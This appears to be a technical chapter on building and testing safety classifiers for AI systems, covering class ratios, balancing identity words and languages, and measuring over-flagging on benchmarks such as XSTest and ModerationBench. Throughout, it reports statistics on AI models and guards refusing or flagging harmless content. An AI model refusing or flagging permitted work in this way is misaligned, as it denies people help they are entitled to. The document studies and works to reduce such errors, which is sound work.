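Published guard datasets usually contain a far higher share of harmful content than live traffic does. Besides HaloGuard and TWGuard, the table includes the data for *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a guard from Ant Group, and for the classifier in *SafeThinker* (2026), a system that defends AI models against harmful requests. The WildGuard row covers only the standalone prompts that its developers disguised by rewriting them.

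| Training data | Examples | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard | 1,259,451 | 35.0% | 47.9% boundary cases, 17.2% ordinary |
| DT-Guard | 811,897 | 39.1% | 55.4%, not divided by type |
| WildGuard, disguised prompts | 22,700 | 49.7% | 50.3%, not divided by type |
| TWGuard | 16,267 | 7.2% | 92.8%, screened for low toxicity |
| SafeThinker | 10,950 | 45.2% | 54.8% ordinary, no boundary cases listed |

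The remaining 5.5% of DT-Guard's examples are labeled "borderline", meaning that a language model gave conflicting votes on them when asked repeatedly. These examples may be harmful or benign, so counting them as benign boundary cases would overstate how well the dataset prepares a classifier to avoid over-flagging.

DT-Guard and SafeThinker have similar shares of harmful content to HaloGuard, but datasets with similar shares can contain very different examples. SafeThinker's 6,000 benign examples come from two general collections of instructions and conversations, so a classifier trained on them may still flag many benign boundary cases. HaloGuard's benign examples are mostly boundary cases, though its developers aimed for a larger share of ordinary examples, 30%, in an English-only version.

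Benign boundary cases can also lead a guard to miss harm. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions. The guard caught more harmful requests, even on unfamiliar benchmarks, but also flagged more harmless text. Adding benign boundary cases from an over-refusal benchmark eliminated the gains on the unfamiliar benchmarks, because the guard learned to discount indirect phrasing. Adding harmless requests worded in the same three ways removed the false positives on indirect phrasing.

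The proportions in these datasets rest more on judgement than on testing. DT-Guard's developers aimed for 55% safe, 40% unsafe and 5% borderline examples, to keep enough unsafe ones while limiting over-refusal. They list seven training variants, but none tests a different ratio of safe to unsafe examples.

A developer can run the missing test on a modest scale. They could start by training three models on the same 5,000 harmful examples and 5,000 boundary cases, adding 5,000 ordinary benign examples for the first, 15,000 for the second and 50,000 for the third. A fourth model could use all 50,000 but weight the classes evenly, to help separate the effect of more data from that of the ratio. The developer should then set each model's threshold so that it flags 1% of the same random sample of benign live traffic, and compare how much harmful content each one misses and how many boundary cases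 it flags. Comparing the models at a threshold of 0.5 instead would mostly measure how far the ratio had shifted their scores.

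## Balancing within words, groups and languages

A training set can have a sensible overall ratio of harmful to benign examples and still teach a classifier to treat a single word as a sign of harm. In the table's example, the dataset is evenly split, but every text containing the word "Muslim" is harmful.

| Texts | Harmful | Benign | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "Muslim" | 200 | 0 | 100% |
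| Without "Muslim" | 4,800 | 5,000 | 49% |
| All | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

A classifier trained on this data can reduce its errors by giving a high score to anything that mentions Muslims, including a Muslim charity's appeal for blankets. Replacing 200 of the benign texts with benign ones that mention Muslims would bring all three rows to 50%.

The first row is a slice, a subset of examples that share one feature. The feature can also be a language, a sentence pattern or a text length. To balance within slices, a developer checks the share of harmful examples in each slice and adds examples where it is far from the share in the whole dataset.

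### Identity words in Wikipedia comments

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, introduced this method in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They had trained a classifier to detect toxic comments, defined as those rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

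Bayes' rule converts these figures into the toxic share of the comments that contain a word:

toxic share with the word = overall toxic share × (frequency in toxic comments / frequency in all comments)

In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set was similar, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The last column of the table is approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

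| Word | Frequency in toxic comments | Frequency in all comments | Implied toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

Harmless comments containing the worst-affected words were rare, so finding and labelling more of them would have been expensive. Dixon and colleagues instead took text containing those words from Wikipedia articles and assumed it was harmless, which was true of 99.5% of the 1,000 samples they checked. They added 4,620 texts in all, enough to bring the toxic share of texts containing each word into line with that of the whole dataset.

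They also balanced each range of text lengths separately. Toxic comments tend to be short, so if all the new texts had been long, the classifier could have kept treating short comments containing the word "gay" as toxic.

The researchers tested the result on 77,000 sentences built from templates, which combined 51 identity terms with harmless and toxic wording. For each term *t*, they compared the false positive rate with the rate for the whole test, then added up the differences:

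false positive difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The sum is zero if the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences at the same rate for every group named. The researchers calculated the same sum for miss rates. They also trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen article texts.

| Training data | False positive difference | Miss rate difference | Ranking of ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
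| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| With random article texts | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| With texts containing the affected words | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

The last column is the probability that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. Adding texts with the affected words reduced the false positive difference by 29% and barely changed this probability. Adding random texts didn't help, so the benefit came from the content of the new texts. The miss rate difference also fell, which means misses were spread more evenly across groups, but the total number of misses may not have fallen.

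Much of the variation between terms remained. This may be because encyclopaedia articles differ from the way people talk about themselves, so the classifier still had few harmless examples of these words in conversation.

### What later work added

Dixon and colleagues chose their words by hand and measured bias on artificial sentences. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) added a large test set of real comments in which people had marked references to identity. It also added measures of bias that don't depend on a threshold.

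Commercial services still relied on identity words years later. When Hartmann and colleagues tested five of them in 2024, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The statements came from a partly synthetic dataset, so the rate could differ on real posts.

A hand-picked list can also omit the features that matter. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search in *UNMASK*. They gave a language model unlabelled training texts and had it propose patterns, each written as a rule a computer can check. They kept the patterns that were associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether a classifier depended on a pattern, they had a model remove the pattern from real texts without changing the correct label, then measured how far the classifier's score fell.

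On a large collection of news-site comments, this method found ten patterns, six of which contained identity words. Ranking single words by their association with toxicity produced ten insults and no identity words. Such a ranking mostly finds words that are real evidence of toxicity, and the shortcuts appear further down the list.

Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the last layer of a BERT classifier on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without each pattern. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities. The lowest of these 16 accuracies rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

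With a different correction method, using the same patterns instead of the ranked words made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities but less accurate on toxic ones. The classifier would therefore wrongly flag fewer people for mentioning these groups, but it would miss more attacks on them.

Balancing words also leaves errors that don't depend on any particular word. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the harmless comments flagged by GPT-4o (2024) contained no offensive term. The test data had more than five times as many harmless comments without offensive terms as with them, so a harmless comment without one was much less likely to be flagged. The paper also found that adding a topic cue before a comment could change how often models flagged it. Developers therefore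 need to check topics as well as vocabulary.

### Sentences shaped like "X is hateful"

A classifier can learn to rely on a sentence pattern even when the words in it vary. Markov and colleagues warned that a model can over-generalise to anything in the form "X is hateful" if the training data is unbalanced. It could then classify "Monday mornings are hateful" as hate speech.

They searched for such shortcuts with input reduction. Starting with a training example that the model scored as harmful, a program deleted one piece of text at a time until the score fell below 0.8. The remaining fragment contained what the model was relying on. For example, if "Why is it that all immigrants are repulsive?" shrank to "repulsive", the model was probably using the insult, but if it shrank to "all immigrants", the model had learned to react to the group.

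The procedure cut examples from an average of 722 characters to 16. The researchers compared the key fragments with keyword lists and the output of other moderation services, and estimated that about 97% were unsafe. This figure may be too high, because the other services could have learned the same shortcuts. The researchers reviewed the remaining 3% by hand and found, among other problems, that full stops contributed to the score and that the model had memorised some long passages. They labelled these fragments and added them to the training data.

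People also tried to provoke errors before each release, which is how the researchers found the high scores for the "#" sign and "I hate black cats!" To correct these errors, they changed the mix of sources and added examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish".

Those templates stop "is selfish" from predicting the label, but every template that names an ethnic group is hateful. Developers who use this method should also include harmless statements about the same groups, as in the right-hand column.

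| Subject | Insulting description | Neutral description |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group | "Latinos are selfish." Harmful | "Latinos are voting today." Benign |
| Object | "Black blankets are selfish." Benign | "Black blankets are on sale." Benign |

The repair only partly worked. Markov and colleagues reported that the word "gay" could still raise the score for hate, and "her" the score for sexual content. Only about 5% of their training examples were in languages other than English, and they had not yet rigorously tested performance in those languages.

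### HaloGuard's language experiment

A classifier can use a language as a shortcut, just as it can use a word. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that in early tests its guard missed harmful prompts more often when they were translated from English. The team then translated harmful prompts into other languages for training but left the benign ones in English. As a result, non-Latin script predicted the harmful label, and the guard flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather.

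The developers next translated each harmful prompt and its benign twin into 46 languages. When they combined all the data without limits, translated benign prompts made up 65.6% of the pool, and the guard caught less harm on English benchmarks, though *HaloGuard 1.0* does not report how much less. The developers then limited each language except English to eight examples per narrow topic. In the released dataset, 37.3% of the examples are in English, 44.7% are translated benign prompts and 18.0% are translated harmful ones.

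The table compares the harmful share of the training data in each language group with the guard's errors on a multilingual test.

| Language group | Harmful share in training | False positive rate, 0.8B | Miss rate, 0.8B | False positive rate, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% |
| Mainly European | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% |
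| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% |

On this test, three of the five other groups did about as well as English or better, though the developers compare them with a much lower English rate from other benchmarks. Chinese script alone no longer seems to cause much over-flagging, but the guard still flags about two-thirds of harmless prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups.

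Translation can also unintentionally unbalance the data. The translating models refused some harmful prompts, typically 5% to 20% per language, and one refusal in Swahili entered the dataset as a harmless prompt. The developers checked only the harmful translations to see whether they kept their original intent. In a trial with Amharic, this check rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that were accurate, so the developers switched it off for some African languages. Developers should therefore count the examples under each label after filtering.

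### Why the class ratio does not explain the failures

The small shares of harmful examples that the developers cite cannot explain the Indic and Southeast Asian failures, because the other three translated groups have even smaller shares. For the Indic languages, the developers propose adding more and cleaner benign boundary cases, which would reduce the harmful share further.

The amount of data does not explain the difference either, at least on average. The eight Indic languages make up 10.5% of the dataset and the 19 languages in the mainly European group make up 25.0%, so both groups average about 1.3% per language. One language could still have too little data.

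The two worst results probably come from one language each. The guard's average across languages matches the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark whose only Indic language is Hindi and only Southeast Asian language is Thai. The results therefore don't show how the guard performs in Tamil or Vietnamese.

Part of the weakness may come from the language model underlying the guard. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested general-purpose models that were not trained on HaloGuard's data, and found more refusals of harmless prompts in the Indic language than in English in all 20 comparisons. Yet the guard described in *IndicGuard* (2026), trained on data in 11 languages, did nearly as well on Hindi prompts as on English ones, scoring about 0.84 and 0.87 out of 1. The test was different, and these scores do not separate false positives from misses.

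HaloGuard's developers could look for the cause by retraining the guard several times, changing only the Hindi data. One version could include more harmful prompts, another could include more benign boundary cases, and a third could replace translations with prompts written by Hindi speakers.

### Finding and filling the gaps

A developer can check a dataset for these problems in four steps:

1. List the suspect features. These include names of groups, alarming words, sentence patterns, topics, languages, text lengths and sources, along with any fragments found by input reduction.
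2. Count the harmful and benign examples with each feature and calculate the harmful share. Where annotators may have misread a dialect, correct the labels first.
3. Add examples under whichever label is short.
4. Count again, retrain the classifier, and edit the feature out of some test examples to see whether the score still depends on it.

If a slice has *h* harmful and *n* benign examples, and the target harmful share is *s*, the number of benign examples to add is:

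*h*(1 − *s*) / *s* − *n*

A negative result means the slice needs more harmful examples instead. The table applies the formula to an invented dataset in which 40% of all examples are harmful.

| Feature | Harmful | Benign | Harmful share | To add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "immigrants" | 340 | 80 | 81% | 430 benign |
| "X is" followed by an insult | 600 | 300 | 67% | 600 benign |
| Written in Hindi | 50 | 450 | 10% | 250 harmful |
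| Contains a question mark | 2,000 | 3,000 | 40% | None |

The Hindi examples would probably lead a classifier to miss harmful content rather than over-flag benign content, because it could learn that Hindi text is usually safe. A developer who checked only for high shares of harmful examples would overlook this problem.

Adding examples to one slice can unbalance another. If all 430 new texts about immigrants were questions, the harmful share of texts with question marks would fall from 40% to 37%. The classifier might also learn that questions about immigrants are safe and statements about them are harmful. The new examples should therefore vary in form and come from several sources.

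Adding examples is usually safer than discarding them. *When More is Less* (2023), a study of medical data from different hospitals, found that discarding data to equalise the share of patients with a disease often improved results for the worst-served group, but not always. Balancing helped more consistently in comparisons between training sets of the same size.

### Why every combination cannot be balanced

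Combinations of topic, language and disguise soon outnumber the examples in a dataset. HaloGuard has 2,940 narrow topics, 46 languages besides English and more than 60 ways to disguise a request. These make over 8 million combinations, more than six times the number of records in its dataset, and each combination would need both harmful and benign examples. HaloGuard instead balances topics, sources, formats and languages separately.

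In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that complete balance would be useless even if a developer could achieve it. In their example of four short reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once under each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". To prevent this, "very good" would have to occur equally often in positive and negative reviews. If every combination of words, up to the length of the longest review, were balanced in this way, nothing in the text would predict the label and the model could learn nothing.

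They accept that partial balancing can still help, so a developer has to choose which features to balance. One way to choose is to estimate how many wrong flags each feature causes. Suppose a word occurs in 0.5% of the 973,000 benign posts in the earlier example and raises the false positive rate on posts containing it by 20 percentage points. It causes about 970 extra wrong flags. A word that occurs in 0.01% of benign posts can cause at most 97, even if the classifier flags every post containing it.

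Ranking groups for repair only by their number of flags would put small groups last, however high their false positive rates. To prevent this, a developer can also set a maximum false positive rate for every identity group and supported language, and improve the classifier's performance on any that exceed it. Combinations of features need attention when there is a specific reason to suspect a problem, such as with short comments that contain "gay" or requests in Hindi about medicine.

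Some features should stay unbalanced because they are real evidence of harm. "I know where you live" is more often a threat than a harmless remark, and including equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples of it could make the classifier miss threats. The training data still needs some harmless uses, such as a message from a delivery driver who has been to the house before.

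## Testing for over-flagging

Even after balancing the training data, developers need to check whether the classifier over-flags. Many test sets are about half harmful and half benign, and developers often summarise the results as accuracy or F1. A classifier can score well on both measures and still flag a large share of harmless traffic.

### What accuracy and F1 leave out

Suppose a developer tests two classifiers on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign posts. The last three rows of the table apply the same error rates to a million posts, of which 2.7% are harmful.

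| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign test posts flagged | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Harmful test posts missed | 20 (2%) | 180 (18%) |
| Accuracy | 89% | 90% |
| F1 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| Benign posts flagged per million | 194,600 | 19,460 |
| Harmful posts missed per million | 540 | 4,860 |
| Precision in use | 12% | 53% |

The test scores are almost equal because an even split gives wrong flags and misses the same weight. In use there are 36 benign posts for every harmful one, so A's wrong flags far outnumber its correct ones. F1 also ignores the benign posts that a classifier correctly lets through:

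F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of harmful items caught, *FP* the number of benign items flagged and *FN* the number of harmful items missed. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign items, a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures the two errors separately. It uses about 200 items from each of seven existing test sets, roughly half of them harmful, and every model decides whether to flag each one. The items include requests to AI models, AI answers, moral judgements and statements about social groups. The table gives average error rates for three of the six general language models and all four guard models. The guard models' averages leave out the moral judgements, which these models were not built to assess.

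| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Aegis 7B (guard) | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B (guard) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | 3.8% | 50.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged a person's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B let through a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The averages give Llama an F1 of about 67 on harmful items, the same as a model would get by flagging everything, and OLMo an F1 of about 59. A developer who chose by that score would pick Llama, which flags 85% of harmless content. Hu ranks models by the average of their F1 scores on the harmful and benign classes, which puts Llama last.

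A model that scores higher on an even split of harmful and benign items can also make more errors when harm is rare. On an even split, Gemma judged 83% of the items correctly and OLMo 68%. If 2.7% of items were harmful, the same false-positive and false-negative rates would make Gemma wrong about 27% of the time and OLMo 11%. OLMo would still miss more than half of the harmful items, so a developer needs both rates whatever the share of harmful items.

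Part of Llama's result comes from how Hu posed the question. The models answered "A" to flag an item and "B" to leave it alone. Swapping the letters cut the share of benign items that Llama flagged in one test set from 97% to 33%, and rewording the instructions cut it to 49%. The general models in the table are also small and old by late 2026, so these figures are more useful for illustrating the two kinds of error than for describing current systems.

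### The four tests

A developer needs four test sets, because a classifier can pass any one of them and fail the others.

| Test | Contents | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sample | Randomly chosen traffic from the product | Precision, false positive rate and miss rate |
| Ordinary benign items | Everyday content in many languages, formats and styles | False positive rate for each language and format |
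| Boundary cases | Benign quotations, satire, fact-checks, medical questions and so on | False positive rate for each type |
| Matched pairs | Harmful and benign examples on the same topic | Share of pairs with both halves judged correctly |

Annotators can label fewer posts from the natural sample if they concentrate on those the classifier flags. In a random sample of 20,000 posts, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful posts and flags 1% of benign ones would flag about 680. Labelling those gives the classifier's precision and a good estimate of its false positive rate, since nearly all the other posts are benign. Misses are harder to measure, because 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged posts would contain only about six harmful ones. Annotators should label flagged and unflagged posts mixed together, without seeing which ones the classifier flagged, so that they don't assume every post is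 suspicious.

Tests for over-flagging need separate results for ordinary items and boundary cases. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for AI models. Two of them led to refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks, but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts with alarming wording by 8 and 16 percentage points.

An average over all boundary cases can also hide a high error rate on one type of case. If a classifier flags 1% of 900 benign medical questions and 50% of 100 benign quotations, its overall false positive rate is only 5.9%.

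### One model on four sets of posts

ModerationBench, a benchmark that Majumdar and colleagues built from Bluesky, has four sets of 1,000 posts. The first is a random sample. The second contains posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, and the third contains the unlabelled posts most similar to those. The fourth comes from verified accounts of organisations such as news outlets, universities and governments, and the annotators found nothing harmful in it.

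The table gives the results for Gemini 3.5, which had the highest F1 on the random sample. The last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and share of harmful posts.

| Set | Harmful posts | Precision | Recall | Benign posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified organisations | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| Random | 2.7% | 55% | 67% | about 1.5% |
| Similar to moderated posts | 34.6% | 80% | 87% | about 12% |
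| Already moderated | 83.7% | 88% | 97% | about 68% |

Gemini 3.5 had its highest precision on the already moderated posts, where it also wrongly flagged the largest share of benign posts. Only about 163 of the moderated posts were benign, so 88% of its flags were correct even though it flagged two-thirds of the benign posts. The other three models in the main comparison followed the same pattern, with precision of 31–44% on the random posts and 87–88% on the moderated ones. A company that tested a classifier only on posts its moderators had already acted on would greatly overestimate the classifier's precision in use.

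On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 60 and Bluesky's own moderation system scored 22. Bluesky's system scored low because it caught only 12% of the harmful posts, but it flagged none of the benign ones.

Majumdar and colleagues also varied the models' instructions. When models received only the name and a short description of each kind of harm, they flagged random posts most often, and far more often than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%.

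Giving the models typical examples of past decisions instead of the full policy had mixed effects. Gemini 3.5's results barely changed. Gemma 4 caught 92% of the harmful posts in the random sample, up from 67%, but its precision fell from 42% to 31%. GPT-5.6 also caught more harmful posts, at slightly lower precision, and began flagging about 1% of the posts from verified organisations. When the researchers instead used the examples most similar to each post, the models over-flagged more, often labelling posts as rude. The models received ten examples of each kind of harm but only ten safe examples in total, all from verified organisations. This imbalance may have contributed to the over-flagging, much as a shortage of benign boundary cases does in training.

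Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to screen AI conversations, did worse than the general model it was built from. Its F1 on the random posts was 14, compared with 44 for the general model, and it flagged 15.3% of the posts from verified organisations, compared with 2.0%. The general model used Bluesky's policy, while the guard used its own. Giving the guard Bluesky's policy reduced its false positives on the organisations' posts to 4.5%, but raised its F1 on the random posts only to 24. Shieldstral, a newer guard designed to follow any policy, flagged 34% of the random posts.

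With its own policy, Llama Guard 4 flagged 11.5% of the random posts and a larger share of the organisations' posts, even though only the random set contained harmful posts. News outlets often write about war and crime, which may explain the difference. Posts from reputable accounts therefore can't replace a sample of everyday content.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

Röttger and Vidgen, who had worked on HateCheck, published XSTest with four colleagues in 2024 to test whether AI models refuse harmless requests. XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026), and researchers calculate the over-refusal rate from the safe ones alone. The safe prompts use alarming words in harmless ways, and the unsafe prompts serve as their counterparts (*CourtGuard*, 2026). OR-Bench, a larger set of prompts, measures the same error. Researchers now use both to test guard models.

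*PGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard from Alibaba, compares several guards on these two benchmarks and on two sets of benign traffic, Alpaca (ordinary instructions) and WildChat (conversations between real users and ChatGPT). The table gives the share of prompts each guard flagged.

| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
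| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| PGuard (one version) | 10.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |

WildGuard had the lowest over-flagging rate on XSTest but one of the highest on OR-Bench, where YuFeng-XGuard had by far the lowest. WildGuard's developers had modelled some of their training prompts on XSTest's categories, which may explain its low rate on that test. Qwen3Guard's rates depend partly on how its "controversial" label is counted, and the comparison counted it as unsafe.

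All five guards flagged less than 1% of Alpaca's tidy instructions but 5–15% of the WildChat prompts. Some of the WildChat prompts may be harmful, so some of those flags may be correct. Still, a developer who tested only on Alpaca would learn little about how a guard behaves with real users.

Results from different studies are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. *PGuard* reports that a detector called GradSafe flagged 5.9% of OR-Bench prompts, but *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports 0.2%. The two studies may have used different prompts or settings.

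A guard can appear to over-flag in one test and under-flag in another. ShieldGemma flagged the fewest benign items of the four guards in Hu's test. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, AI reasoning and AI answers. In that test, ShieldGemma wrongly flagged safe content much more often than it missed harm. Llama Guard 4 over-flagged Bluesky posts, but in *TRACE* it mostly erred by missing harm. PolyGuard-8B was among the most balanced on prompts, with a false positive rate of 9.1% and a miss rate of 9.6%. Published results can help a developer shortlist guards, but the choice should depend on tests with the developer's own policy and traffic.

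### Scoring pairs

Scoring matched pairs is stricter than scoring each item separately, because a pair counts as correct only if the classifier judges both items correctly. Random guessing gets half of the items right but only a quarter of the pairs.

The separate error rates set limits on the paired score. If a classifier flags a share *f* of the benign halves and misses a share *m* of the harmful halves, then:

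1 − *f* − *m* ≤ share of pairs correct ≤ 1 − max(*f*, *m*)

On the XSTest items in Hu's benchmark, OLMo flagged 9% of the safe prompts and missed 16% of the unsafe ones. Suppose each safe prompt were paired with an unsafe one. OLMo would classify both prompts correctly in 75% of pairs if no pair contained both errors, and in up to 84% if the errors overlapped as much as possible. Llama flagged 97% of the safe prompts and missed none of the unsafe ones, so it would classify both correctly in 3% of pairs.

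*Safety for Whom?* tested AI models on held-out pairs, with 1,539 prompts on each side, and reported a refusal rate for each side. Those two rates give a range for the paired score, but calculating the exact score requires the result for each pair.

Keeping the scores as well as the verdicts helps a developer choose a remedy. The table assumes a threshold of 0.5.

| Score of harmful half | Score of benign half | Result | Possible remedy |
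|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | Both correct | None needed |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | Benign half flagged | Higher threshold |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | Harmful half missed | Lower threshold |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | Benign half flagged | Better training examples |

No threshold can correct the last pair, because its benign example scores higher than its harmful one. If many pairs need a higher threshold and many others need a lower one, changing the threshold will fix some pairs but cause errors in others. The classifier then needs better training examples for those pairs as well.

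### How many test items are enough

A classifier that flags none of 300 benign test items can still have a false positive rate of about 1%. If its true rate is *f*, the chance that it makes no errors on *n* independent items is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 3 / *n*

| Benign items tested, with no errors | Highest plausible false positive rate |
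|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In *HE-Guardrail*, a detector called JBShield flagged none of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. Its true flagging rate on such prompts could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 wrong flags per million prompts. Llama Guard flagged 22 of the same 1,000, so its true rate is probably between 1.5% and 3.3%. The study attributes JBShield's low rate to permissive detection, so the low rate doesn't show that JBShield is the better guard.

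Small test sets also make small differences look more important than they are. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) report that their new guard, LR-Guard, flagged 4.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 4.8% for their previous guard. With 250 safe prompts, that is 10 errors against 12, and LR-Guard's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7%. ModerationBench's random set is also too small to measure misses precisely. It contains only about 27 harmful posts, so Gemini 3.5's recall, measured at 67%, could be as low as 48% or as high as 81%.

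Ranking very different models takes fewer items than proving that an error rate is low. Hu found that 100 items from each test set were enough to reproduce the ranking of the five main models. But a developer who wants to rule out a false positive rate above 1% for each of 20 types of boundary case needs at least 6,000 items, and more if the classifier makes any errors.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. Thirty sentence templates, each filled with ten group names, produce 300 items, but a classifier that handles one version correctly will often handle the other nine correctly too. The 300 items may provide little more evidence than 30 separate sentences. Developers should count templates or original sources as well as items.

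### When the test labels are wrong

Some of a classifier's apparent errors are labeling mistakes in the test. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with the labels in English benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the label was wrong in 731 cases, the guard was wrong in 648, and 41 were too ambiguous to settle.

Most of the wrong labels were on benign items labelled as harmful. Of the guard's apparent misses, 77% were mislabelled, including requests for a joke about men, 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" and a plan for world domination. Only 3% of its apparent false positives were mislabelled. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. The false positive rate fell mainly because the corrections increased the number of benign items, while the number of wrong flags stayed almost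 the same.

The developers judged their own model by their own policy, so the 77% is not an independent estimate of benchmark errors. A platform that bans jokes about men as a group could reasonably keep the original label. The 3% is more credible, because the developers also had an interest in blaming the benchmarks for false positives but didn't.

The audit also covered only the guard's apparent failures, so correcting labels was likely to improve its results. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items labelled harmful, 100 of which are actually harmless, and 1,000 correctly labelled benign items. A guard that flags all 100 mislabelled items and 40 of the benign ones has a reported false positive rate of 4%. Its true rate is 140 out of 1,100, or 12.7%. An audit of its failures would miss the 100 mislabelled items, because the benchmark counts them as successes. Auditors should therefore also review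 a random sample of the items on which the classifier and the label agree, without seeing the label or the classifier's output.

Some benchmarks have more disputed labels than others. Hu had two language models relabel 25 items from each of six test sets without seeing the original labels. Both models agreed with all 25 XSTest labels but much less with the Aegis labels (kappas of 0.68 and 0.61). The XSTest result supports the expectation in *CourtGuard* that that benchmark's labels would rarely be disputed, though 25 items are too few to be sure.

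Automatic scoring can also introduce errors. *Safety for Whom?* used WildGuard to classify whether an AI model had refused a request, and counted unreadable verdicts as non-refusals. If many verdicts were unreadable, this would make over-refusal look rarer than it was. A developer can avoid this by counting unreadable verdicts separately.

### Familiar tests and unfamiliar traffic

A test is contaminated if its items, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A classifier may then recognise the items without having learned the rule. Even if the items are new, training on other examples from the same collection can make a classifier familiar with their style and labelling. The WildGuard and Aegis guards had been trained on data that overlapped with the test sets named after them, so Hu reported those results separately.

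Islam and colleagues trained three versions of LR-Guard, each on the training portion of a different dataset, and tested each version on all three datasets. The table gives the share of safe test prompts that each version flagged.

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 16.5% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 40.1% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| ToxicChat | 12.4% | 6.6% | 1.4% |

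The version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 4% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 6% of those from its own dataset, but 40% of those from Aegis 2.0. Differences between the datasets' rules, and disputed labels in Aegis 2.0, could account for some of the 40%. The version trained on ToxicChat had low false positive rates on all three tests, but it missed 28% of the harmful prompts from Aegis 2.0 and 37% of those from WildGuardMix, compared with 15% from its own dataset. Testing either version only on its own dataset would have overstated how well it performed on other data.

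A developer can check whether a classifier has learned only a public benchmark's examples by writing new items of the same kinds. If the classifier flags 2% of XSTest's safe prompts but 10% of new ones built on the same principles, it has probably learned XSTest's particular examples. The developer should also keep a private test set and replace any items used to guide repairs. Once the training data contains examples written to correct an error on a test item, that item no longer measures how the classifier handles unfamiliar content.

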